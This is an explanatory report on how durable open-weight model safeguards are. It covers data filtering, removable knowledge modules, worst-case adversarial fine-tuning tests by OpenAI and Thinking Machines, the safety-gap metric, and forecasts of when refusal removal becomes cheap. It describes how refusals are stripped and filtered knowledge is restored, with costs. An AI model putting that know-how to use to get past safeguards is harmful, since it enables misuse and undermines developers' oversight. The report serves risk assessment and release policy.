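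Hacking is a harder case because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix. Removing everything useful for attacks would also damage the programming ability that many users want. Moonshot's narrower removal lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on its exploit test by only 9.5 points.

### Replications and larger models

In later studies, filtering removed knowledge selectively, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the training compute to match the token-filtered model on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered one. Removing individual tokens works better because it catches medical passages in otherwise unrelated documents and spares the harmless text around them.

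The 7,000-fold figure measures how much the model failed to learn, and restoring the knowledge is far easier than a reader might infer from it. Relearning took only about 13 times as many tokens as after RMU, a common method of suppressing knowledge after pretraining. With document filtering, it took 1.5 times as many as after RMU.

Maiwald and colleagues studied models that predict protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made predictions worse for viral proteins but hardly changed them for other proteins. Further training on the removed data restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

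*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the least favourable result for filtering. Glarou and Jaggi trained a model with 1 billion parameters without the most medical fifth of its training text. After 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Their remedy is to follow every 50 ordinary training steps with one that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. Matching the unfiltered model then took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 20 times as many, and performance on general text barely declined.

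The table gives the compute cost of one successful run at $2.74 an hour. The protein row uses the GPU-hours that Maiwald and colleagues estimate, and the other rows use the 6ND formula.

| Study | Model | Training to restore | Measure | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B | 305M tokens or more | Biology questions | $24 or more |
| Shilov and colleagues, strict filter | 254M | 92M tokens | Predicting biology articles | $0.27 |
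| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | 1B | 0.10M tokens | Predicting medical papers | Under $0.01 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter and suppression | 1B | 2.09M tokens | Predicting medical papers | $0.02 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3B, protein | 12–20 H100-hours | Predicting viral proteins | $33–$55 |

The token counts for text models differ by a factor of about 3,000, and much of that difference probably comes from how the studies measured recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, well before it can answer questions about their content. Small models with little training also have less to relearn, because even the unfiltered version knows little medicine. The figure from O'Brien and colleagues is the most relevant to misuse because it is based on answering questions.

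These models are all much smaller than today's leading open-weight models. If 305 million tokens were also enough for Inkling, which uses 41 billion parameters per token, the compute would cost about $143. If the number of tokens needed grew in proportion to the pretraining data, a model of that size trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 17 billion, costing about $7,800. The evidence from text models favours the lower figure. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens as their size increased ninefold, although the larger ones had trained on more text. But the larger protein models needed more tokens, so it is still unclear which estimate is closer.

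### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A developer who filters the training data must choose between a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge and one that has it, or pay to train both. A newer approach trains one model on all the data but concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a part of it that the developer can delete.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the model. The layer's output is

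output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

Here h is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, for example, the core and the virology module both process the text. Every training step updates the module, but only some update the core, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. Deleting the module then leaves a model similar to one trained on filtered data.

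They tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, using models of up to 5 billion parameters. The results were close to those of data filtering, and one training run produced five versions of the model, which would take five runs with filtering. A developer could publish the model without its modules and keep the full version for vetted users. The developer would have to remove the modules from the published file, since anyone could switch a disabled module back on. The cybersecurity result measures how well the model predicts research papers, which is different from being able to break into a computer.

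Shilov and colleagues use a similar method that is less affected by labelling mistakes. Text labelled as dangerous updates only a reserved set of weights, which the developer later sets to zero. Dangerous text that was missed in labelling can update any weight, but it mostly changes the reserved ones because those already handle the subject. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. However, it took 6% more compute to reach a given level of general ability.

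Neither method makes the missing knowledge much harder to restore than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues' model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and 13 million after RMU. Roland and colleagues' model resisted retraining about as well as filtered models. However, their attacks used only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect larger attacks to recover some of the knowledge.

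## Testing the worst case before release

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals, and filtering the training data only makes what the developer left out harder to restore. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs to know what it could do after a skilled attacker had altered it. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer makes its own model as dangerous as an attacker could make it, then compares the result with what people can already obtain.

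Developers have more often published refusal rates, which describe only the unaltered model, as Wallace and colleagues point out. These rates also differ little between models. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists scores between 98.5% and 99.8% for six open-weight models on StrongREJECT, a test of how models handle harmful requests. Readers can't tell from these scores which of the six would help an attacker most once it complied.

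### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100-hour, $1 million, the low end of that budget, buys about 365,000 hours, roughly 166 times the GPU time Anthropic spent removing GLM-5.3's refusals.

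The researchers trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without lowering its scores on science questions. They also tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from dangerous there and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

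OpenAI calls the level of ability that worries it "High", which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers used OpenAI's closed model o3 as their main comparison because the company had judged it to be below that level. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

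On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but it clearly beat all three rivals on only one test, where the unaltered gpt-oss also beat them. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from new technology, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. The results were a little less reassuring. On average, the altered model scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web access and about the same as o3. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison. The evaluation organization METR and the researcher Daniel Kang also gave feedback on the study.

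Extra training helped very little in cybersecurity. The researchers tested the models on practice hacking challenges and small simulated networks. On professional-level challenges, the altered model improved by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches.

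OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. The findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to raise its abilities, but it only worked around the refusals of the rival open-weight models. The rivals' scores therefore understate what an attacker could get from them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little risk. It also means the study cannot show how dangerous the existing open-weight models already were.

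The comparison with o3 may be biased the other way, because it used a version that never refuses, which was not available to the public. Wallace and colleagues treat that version as an upper limit on what someone could extract from the public o3 with hostile prompts, or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. If real users got less than that out of o3, a model that matched the never-refusing version and ran on anyone's hardware added more than the scores suggest.

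The test may also have fallen short of the worst case. The researchers give three main reasons: their specialist training data was small and incomplete, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Leaving out that material may matter little, since halving some of the biology data had not visibly weakened gpt-oss. The simple tools are a bigger concern, because web access and the removal of refusals accounted for most of the improvement in biology.

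Some of the differences could also have been due to chance. One biology test had 52 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Comparing two models on the same questions narrows the margin somewhat, but a test this small cannot reliably detect a gap of a few points.

### What Thinking Machines tested and published

Thinking Machines ran a similar but narrower test on Inkling before releasing the weights in July 2026. The company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects and on cybersecurity. Thinking Machines reports that the altered models gave no new help with dangerous tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

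The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but the training it describes was meant to make the models comply, which matches the first of OpenAI's two alterations. An attacker who also trained Inkling to be better at biology or hacking might get further than the company did.

Four outside organizations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested the weapons-related subjects and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Where they examined safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

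Thinking Machines published much less evidence than OpenAI had. Its model card gives refusal scores for Inkling and its competitors but no scores for dangerous biology or hacking, with or without refusals. It covers the altered models in part of one sentence. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) does the same and reaches the same conclusion. Neither card states how much an attacker was assumed to spend or which models the altered versions were compared with. Outsiders can therefore check only the safety scores for refusals, and Thinking Machines itself says refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

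Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling would make an existing harmful ability easier to use, for instance because the model accepts images and sound or is easy to customize. This was useful to consider because test scores don't measure ease of use. A model that gives people the same ability on cheaper hardware can add risk even if it doesn't outscore existing models on any test.

### The safety gap

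Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, put a number on how much a model's refusals are holding back. They first define

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of related open-ended requests that it answers. The safety gap is the product of accuracy and compliance after safeguards are removed, minus their product before.

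In Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap in effective capability with and without safeguards widened with size. Larger models answered more biology questions correctly, and all the models complied far more often without their safeguards. Suppose a small model answers 40% of the questions correctly and a large one 80%, and that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10% to 90% in both. Effective capability, which is accuracy times compliance, then rises from 0.04 to 0.36 in the small model, a gap of 0.32, and from 0.08 to 0.72 in the large one, a gap of 0.64. The large model's gap is twice as wide because its accuracy is twice as high.

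Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should estimate the gap before training, while they can still change the model's size and how much they invest in safety.

The gap is less useful for comparing finished models, because it is smaller when a model refuses poorly to begin with. If the large model in the example had complied with 80% of requests from the start, its gap would be only 0.08, though the altered version would be just as dangerous. For a release decision, the score after safeguards are removed matters more than the gap. That score is also flawed, because a model that knows no biology would score 0.25 by always complying and guessing at four-option questions. Dombrowski and colleagues add that their toolkit has only two ways of removing safeguards and uses small datasets that may not reveal everything a model can do. It also does not train models to become more capable, so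 like the Inkling study it covers only part of the worst case.

### Which releases report a test

Published worst-case tests are rare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering tests. Their statement seems to predate Inkling. Inkling and Inkling-Small bring the total to three models from two companies.

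In the table, "not checked" leaves the question open. It does not mean that the developer ran no test.

| Model | Launched | Worst-case fine-tuning test by the developer | Other testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | Yes, with scores | SecureBio, on biology |
| Inkling | Jul 2026 | Yes, conclusions only | Four outside organizations |
| Inkling-Small | Jul 2026 | Yes, conclusions only | Outside testing before release |
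| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | Not checked | British and American government tests of hacking ability |
| GLM-5.3 | Aug 2026 | Not checked | Vetted security partners, before wider access |
| Qwen3.8 | Aug 2026 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Oct 2026 | Not checked | Moonshot's comparison with a version trained on cyberattack material |
| Mistral Large 4 | Oct 2026 | Not checked | Not checked |
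| Inkling 2 Small | Nov 2026 | Not checked | Outside testing planned before release of the weights |
| Ergo | Dec 2026 | Not checked | Not checked |

Some of the other tests come close to a worst-case test, including Moonshot's comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The version trained with cyberattack material led by 9.5 points, which gives a rough idea of what someone could gain by training the released model on such material.

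The government tests of Kimi K3 also went beyond ordinary use to measure its hacking ability directly. The agencies could do this because the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. They compared it with closed American models whose safeguards were switched off. In 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never took full control of the program, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. Because of how the model was hosted, the agencies ran only some of their tests, and the published account does not mention any attempt to train K3 to hack better.

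Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.3, has endorsed worst-case testing in principle. In their joint framework, Zhipu and Concordia AI call adversarial fine-tuning tests a necessary step before an open-weight release. According to Tse and colleagues, Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first gave access to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then opened access more widely, and published the weights last.

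Releasing a model in stages also lets outsiders try to alter it while the developer can still keep the weights private. Thinking Machines Lab held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing. When it launched Inkling 2 Small on 5 November, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's service from the first day. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. A week leaves little time to repeat a study like OpenAI's, but it is enough to check how easily the model's refusals can be removed and what it can do without them.

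### The choices that shape a result

These tests have no common standard, and Casper and colleagues warn that without one, developers could game their evaluations with superficial safeguards. Even careful developers could reach different conclusions about the same model if they set up their tests differently.

How far testers push the model depends on the budget they assume an attacker has. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on other people's tools; skilled developers with one machine; professional teams that can fine-tune a whole model; and well-resourced actors comparable to the model's developer. OpenAI's imagined attacker is close to the top of this range. Testing only for the weaker groups would be a mistake, because a professional team can publish an altered model that ordinary users then download. But a single result for the strongest attacker does not show at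 what budget the danger begins. Forecasters would learn much more from a test that reported the model's abilities after $1,000, $100,000 and $1 million of further training.

Comparison models need the same treatment as the model under test, which gets expensive. If OpenAI had spent $1 million on gpt-oss and the same on each of its three open-weight rivals, the total would have been $4 million. A cheaper compromise is to remove the refusals from every model and give the full training only to the strongest rival. The models also need comparable tools. Wallace and colleagues tested Perplexity's research service, which appeared to be built on DeepSeek-R1, to estimate what web access would add to that model.

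Expert data affects both training and measurement. A developer without specialists may fail to improve its model and wrongly conclude that nobody could. It may also lack people who can write questions whose answers aren't online, or show how well a human expert does on them. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so even a very high score would not have proved that the model could help someone cause harm. Outside specialists such as SecureBio can supply some of this expertise to several developers, so that each doesn't have to build its own.

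Testers also have to decide when to stop. After its main training run, OpenAI tried several other ways of improving gpt-oss at hacking, and none added more than four percentage points. That is a sensible reason to stop, but a plateau can mean either that the model has reached its limit or that the testers have run out of good ideas. Strictly, simulated tampering gives a better lower bound on what someone could extract from a model, not the tighter upper bound that Tse and colleagues describe, because a failed attempt never rules out a more successful one.

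The number of attempts per task needs a limit too. Wallace and colleagues fitted their hacking results to the curve

share of tasks solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for retries that repeat the same mistakes. From this they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own machine could make that many attempts. Someone attacking a live system probably could not, because hundreds of failures would attract attention. The right limit on attempts therefore depends on the kind of attack the developer is worried about.

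A developer under pressure to launch could end testing as soon as the results look reassuring. To prevent this, it could decide beforehand how much to spend on the tests and what score would delay the release. Thinking Machines has said it plans to publish such stop conditions but has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage of access to the next.

### How a result ages

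A released model's worst case can get worse after the developer has finished testing it, because people can learn to do more with the same weights. Poor time management and tool use were the main weaknesses that limited gpt-oss at hacking, and better software for running agents can help a model with both. New training methods can raise its abilities further, and AI agents can now do some of the labour that OpenAI's imagined attacker would have had to pay for.

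The risk a released model adds beyond that of other available models usually shrinks over time. OpenAI measured gpt-oss against the open-weight models of mid-2025, and people can now download much stronger ones. An attacker today would have little reason to start from gpt-oss, so whether it was slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 now matters little in practice.

Low scores can become outdated especially fast. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks run by the security company Irregular. Closed models began solving some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, has since done so too, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. When every model scores 0%, as on OpenAI's simulated networks, the test cannot show how close any of them is to succeeding. Giving partial credit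 or testing models with hints would provide more warning.

Tse and colleagues advise developers to retest after any material change to a model's training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. These triggers suit a model still under development. After release, the relevant changes mostly come from outside the developer, so it would also need to retest when someone publishes a better fine-tuning method or agent tool. The developer could no longer withdraw the weights, but it could warn the people who defend against misuse and correct its assumptions before releasing the next model.

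## Forecasting how long a safeguard will last

After release, a model's safeguards stay the same while the cost of removing them keeps changing. To forecast when a safeguard will stop protecting people, we need to know what removing it costs today, how fast that cost is falling, and how much the people who want to remove it can spend. Forecasting when a dangerous ability will be available without safeguards also requires estimating how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

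### Fitting the published trend

The figures that Volkov compiled for 2022 to 2024 are the obvious place to look for a rate. They fall from about 223 GPU-hours to five minutes, or 0.083 hours, which is 11.4 halvings in two years:

halving time = 24 months ÷ log₂(223 ÷ 0.083) ≈ 2.1 months

The 2023 figure does not affect this result, because the slope of a trend line through three evenly spaced points depends only on the outer two. The 2022 and 2024 figures are not comparable, because only the 2024 figure measures the removal of refusals. The result also depends on which dates and models the forecaster compares. Dating the 2022 estimate to March 2023, when Stanford released the model behind it, gives a halving time of 1.4 months. Comparing models of similar size gives 2.9 months.

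If the cost had kept halving every 2.1 months, removing an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals would now take a fiftieth of a second, less time than it takes to load the model. Volkov expected the decline to slow, and forecast that the cost would fall by a factor of 2 to 10 in 2025. One of the 2024 runs cost nothing because it used a free cloud GPU. Once removal costs less than a dollar, further savings don't change who can afford it.

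Later evidence suggests that the cost is falling much more slowly. By the 4ND formula, a run on 5,000 examples of 400 tokens each would cost about 12 cents on an H100 at the October 2026 price. Volkov put the cost of a similar run at under 50 cents in July 2024. Even if that run cost the full 50 cents, the cost has since halved only about every 13 months. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the cost of changing a given small model halves every year, and cautious to assume that it halves every six months. Neither rate applies to the newest and largest models, such as GLM-5.3, whose refusals still cost thousands of dollars to remove.

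### How long a defence buys

Suppose that removing a model's safeguards would cost C today without any special defence, and that a defence multiplies the cost by k. If costs halve every h years, then after t years removal costs

kC × 2^(−t/h)

Protection ends when this falls to B, a price that no longer deters the people who want the safeguard gone. Solving for t gives

protection time = h × log₂(kC ÷ B)

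If removing a safeguard costs $50 (C), a defence multiplies that cost by 100 (k), and an attacker will spend up to $500 (B), the defence raises the removal cost to $5,000, ten times the attacker's limit. The cost must halve about 3.3 times, or log₂(10), to fall to $500. Protection therefore lasts about 3.3 years if costs halve every year and 1.7 years if they halve every six months.

| Strength of the defence | B = $500, h = 1 year | B = $500, h = 6 months | B = $5,000, h = 1 year |
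|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | None | None | None |
| k = 100 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | None |
| k = 1,000 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |

Doubling the strength of a defence adds only one halving time to its life, while an attacker with twice the budget takes one away.

Developers have to estimate k from tests, which tend to overstate it. Even a large k can provide little protection if C is small. Under the earlier assumptions, breaking TAR costs about $76, including a search for settings. That is roughly 150 times Volkov's 50 cents for an undefended model of the same size, but anyone with $100 can still afford it.

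The formula also assumes that every part of the cost falls at the same rate, but an expert's time may not get cheaper when GPUs do. If F is the part of the cost that stays fixed, then

protection time = h × log₂((kC − F) ÷ (B − F))

With F at $200 and the rest of the cost halving every year, protection in the example lasts 4 years instead of 3.3. If F is $500 or more, the cost stays above B until someone finds a way around the fixed part. A safeguard that forces attackers to collect scarce data could therefore outlast one that only forces them to rent more GPUs.

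### One shared copy

B should be the budget of the best-funded person who might publish a modified copy, not of a typical misuser, because later users can download that copy for free. In the example, a defence that would stop people with $500 for 3.3 years gives no protection if one person with $5,000 is willing to share a modified copy.

How long a safeguard lasts also depends on how many people can afford to remove it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance per year of removing the safeguard and publishing the model. With 10 such people, the safeguard has a 90% chance of lasting the year. With 100 the chance is 37%, and with 1,000 it is close to zero. As costs fall, more people can afford removal, so the safeguard usually fails before the typical misuser could afford to remove it alone.

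Judging by GLM-5.3 and Llama 3 70B, ordinary refusals have lasted from a few days to about three weeks. A forecaster should treat a model's protection as over once the first good modified copy appears.

### Forecasts for three kinds of change

The forecasts below project the costs documented earlier two years ahead. The low end assumes that today's lowest cost halves twice, and the high end assumes that today's highest cost doesn't fall at all. The forecasts are judgements based on a few cases, and they leave out wages except where the table mentions experts.

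| Change | Late 2026 | End of 2028 | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, small model | $50–$450 | $12–$450 | Usable text in the language |
| Field, drawing out an ability the model has | $9–$95 | $2–$95 | Choice of examples |
| Field, teaching expert judgement | About $25,000 | About $25,000 | Experts' time |
| Removing refusals, familiar small model | Under $1 | Under $1 | None, already negligible |
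| Removing refusals, new and very large model | $1,200–$6,000 | $300–$6,000 | Search for settings |
| Restoring filtered knowledge, 7B model | $24–$960, plus data | $6–$960, plus data | Obtaining the text |

The high-end estimates for language and for drawing out an ability are five times the compute cost of the Tajik and s1 runs, respectively, to allow for failed attempts. The $25,000 is an illustrative figure for paying experts $100 an hour to label 5,000 documents at three minutes each.

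Better base models should make language adaptation cheaper. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. If some of that extra text is in smaller languages, a new model will need less additional training in them. For a language with few books or websites, the cost of collecting text from speakers will matter more than improvements in the base model.

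The forecast for a given field depends on whether a program can check the answers. If it can, as in mathematics, the cost of re-specializing a model should keep falling as compute gets cheaper. Cheaper GPUs save almost nothing in fields where only experts can judge the answers, although the cost would fall if models learned to make some of those judgements.

Growth in training data could also make refusals easier to remove, if the elasticity theory of Ji and colleagues is right and developers don't expand their safety data at the same pace. But more pretraining might make filtered knowledge harder to restore, because an attacker may then need more text to match an unfiltered model.

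### Where costs could level off or rise

The largest open-weight models are getting larger. Kimi K3 is the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights fill ten B300s, which rent for about $109 an hour at the late November price, not counting any extra memory for training. If the biggest models double in size again, the cheapest cluster that can hold one will cost about twice as much.

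That raises the cost of altering the best available model, but smaller models keep reaching levels of ability that once required larger ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier. Someone who needs only today's level of ability can therefore wait for a smaller model to reach it.

Hardware prices depend on whether supply keeps up with demand. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described demand for tokens as growing much faster than supply, which fits this year's rise in hardware rents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that supply is also growing quickly, with the computing capacity added each quarter doubling every nine months. Rents could rise or fall over the next two years. If they doubled, protection that depends on compute alone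 would last one halving time longer.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks could cost far more than any adaptation described so far, because the model has to generate every attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the price of one 100-million-token attempt at a simulated attack on a company network at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. Training on 1,000 tasks of that length, with 32 attempts at each, would cost about $1.5 million with GLM-5.2 and $38,000 with V4 Pro. Someone also has to build the practice tasks and a grader that the model can't cheat. These costs would slow an attacker who wanted to teach a model new skills, but they don't apply to removing refusals.

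### The lag between closed and open models

People can remove an open-weight model's safeguards only once the model exists. Published estimates of how long open-weight models take to match closed ones range from about two to ten months.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026, up from three months for 2023 to October 2025. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. An open model therefore counted as caught up even if its score was slightly lower. When the researchers required its score to be higher, the estimate rose to six months.

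Epoch AI warns that even this estimate of the lag may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and closed developers don't always release their best models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI tested the same model on a set of benchmarks fixed in advance, some of them private, and found a lag of about eight months. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

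The lag also varies by subject. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar to a closed model from December 2025 overall and to one from February 2026 in hacking. AISI puts the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 was still 6 to 7 months behind.

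A single figure can also hide which tasks a model still cannot do. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Someone who can make ten attempts should be judged by the best of them, so averages can make an open model look further from a dangerous ability than it is.

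The lag grows every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, according to Raschka.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open model, general ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
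| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can finish | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | About 3 months |

Extending a trend in the lag has already produced one wrong forecast. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used a straight line to predict the day open models would catch up, but on that day the best one was still 93 days behind. Much of the apparent progress had come from coding, where the lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two. The average over all 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

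It would also be a mistake to extrapolate from Mozilla's figures, which show the length of task that open models can finish doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up around August 2027. It is safer to assume that open models will stay four to eight months behind, since most estimates fall in that range.

### From two estimates to a date

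The date on which an ability becomes available without safeguards is approximately

date a closed model first has it + lag + protection time

Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous new ability in early December 2026. An open-weight model should match it between April and August 2027. If refusals are the open-weight model's only safeguard, someone will probably publish a modified copy within a month, so the ability would become available without safeguards between April and September. If we use the wider range of three to ten months for the lag, that would happen between March and November.

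A durable safeguard would delay this for long only if every comparable open-weight model had one. By Raschka's figures, the leading Chinese and American open-weight models are about three months apart. If the first model to match the ability were perfectly protected and an unprotected rival followed three months later, the protection would add three months of delay.

| Safeguards on open-weight models | Protection time | Ability available without safeguards |
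|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | Up to 1 month | April to September 2027 |
| Durable on the first model, missing from a rival three months later | 3 months | July to November 2027 |
| Durable on all comparable models, as in the worked example | 1.7 to 3.3 years | Late 2028 to late 2030 |

The last row is hypothetical, because outside testers have not yet confirmed a defence that strong. The dates also assume access to a server. A model that capable might not run on a home computer until the end of 2027, if consumer hardware still trails the frontier by about a year.

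A recent case fits the first row. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. In July, AISI cautioned that its measured lag could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat such a jump. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues judged it to be similarly good at building exploits.

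The forecast method would have given a range of August 2026 to January 2027 for this ability, so GLM-5.3 arrived at the early end. One case is weak support for the method, especially since some of the lag estimates include GLM-5.3 itself. Barry's longer lag suggests that GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview at every kind of hacking, but it is still capable enough to matter. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, it built working exploits for six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

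### What would change the forecast

The strongest evidence for longer protection would be a serious but failed attempt by an outside team to remove a safeguard. If skilled testers spent $10,000 on a current large model without success, and $500 was still too low a cost to deter anyone, the formula would give more than four years of protection, assuming the cost halves every year. The estimate should drop to zero as soon as anyone publishes a capable modified copy, so forecasters should check model-sharing sites in the weeks after a release.

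AI agents could shorten the time a safeguard lasts even if GPU prices stayed the same. If an agent could find working settings on its own, the cost of re-specializing very large models would fall quickly towards the low end of the forecast. Scarcer training data or a lasting rise in GPU rental prices would raise the cost.

Several flagship open models in a row outside the four-to-eight-month range would justify revising the estimated lag between closed and open models, particularly if the results came from private tests. One unusually good or bad release is not enough, because the lag rises and falls with every release. The forecast also depends on who still publishes weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. A ban, or a decision by the leading Chinese companies to keep their best models closed, could lengthen the lag by years.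 If closed developers held back their strongest models, the measured lag would shrink even if open models had stopped improving.

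## What the cost trend means for release decisions

Removing refusals from small models is already so cheap that a further fall in price would change little. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should assume that someone will soon remove the refusals. Falling prices matter more for altering the largest models, teaching a model dangerous new skills, and restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out.

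Cheap modification also makes a release more useful. For instance, the Edinburgh team could make its 54 language models only because IBM had published the weights the team started from. A developer has to weigh both effects when deciding whether to publish the weights, widen access in stages, publish a smaller or filtered model, wait, or keep the weights private.

### Publishing the weights

The usual argument for publishing is that the marginal risk is low, meaning the release adds little to what people can already do with existing models and other sources. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a way to judge this. An assessor names a specific threat, works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope, and then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department,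 also focused on marginal risk in its 2024 report on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government keep watching for signs that it should act.

OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines to Inkling. Thinking Machines argued that people could already download models at least as strong as Inkling in the dangerous subjects, so defenders already faced that level of ability. The company expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier.

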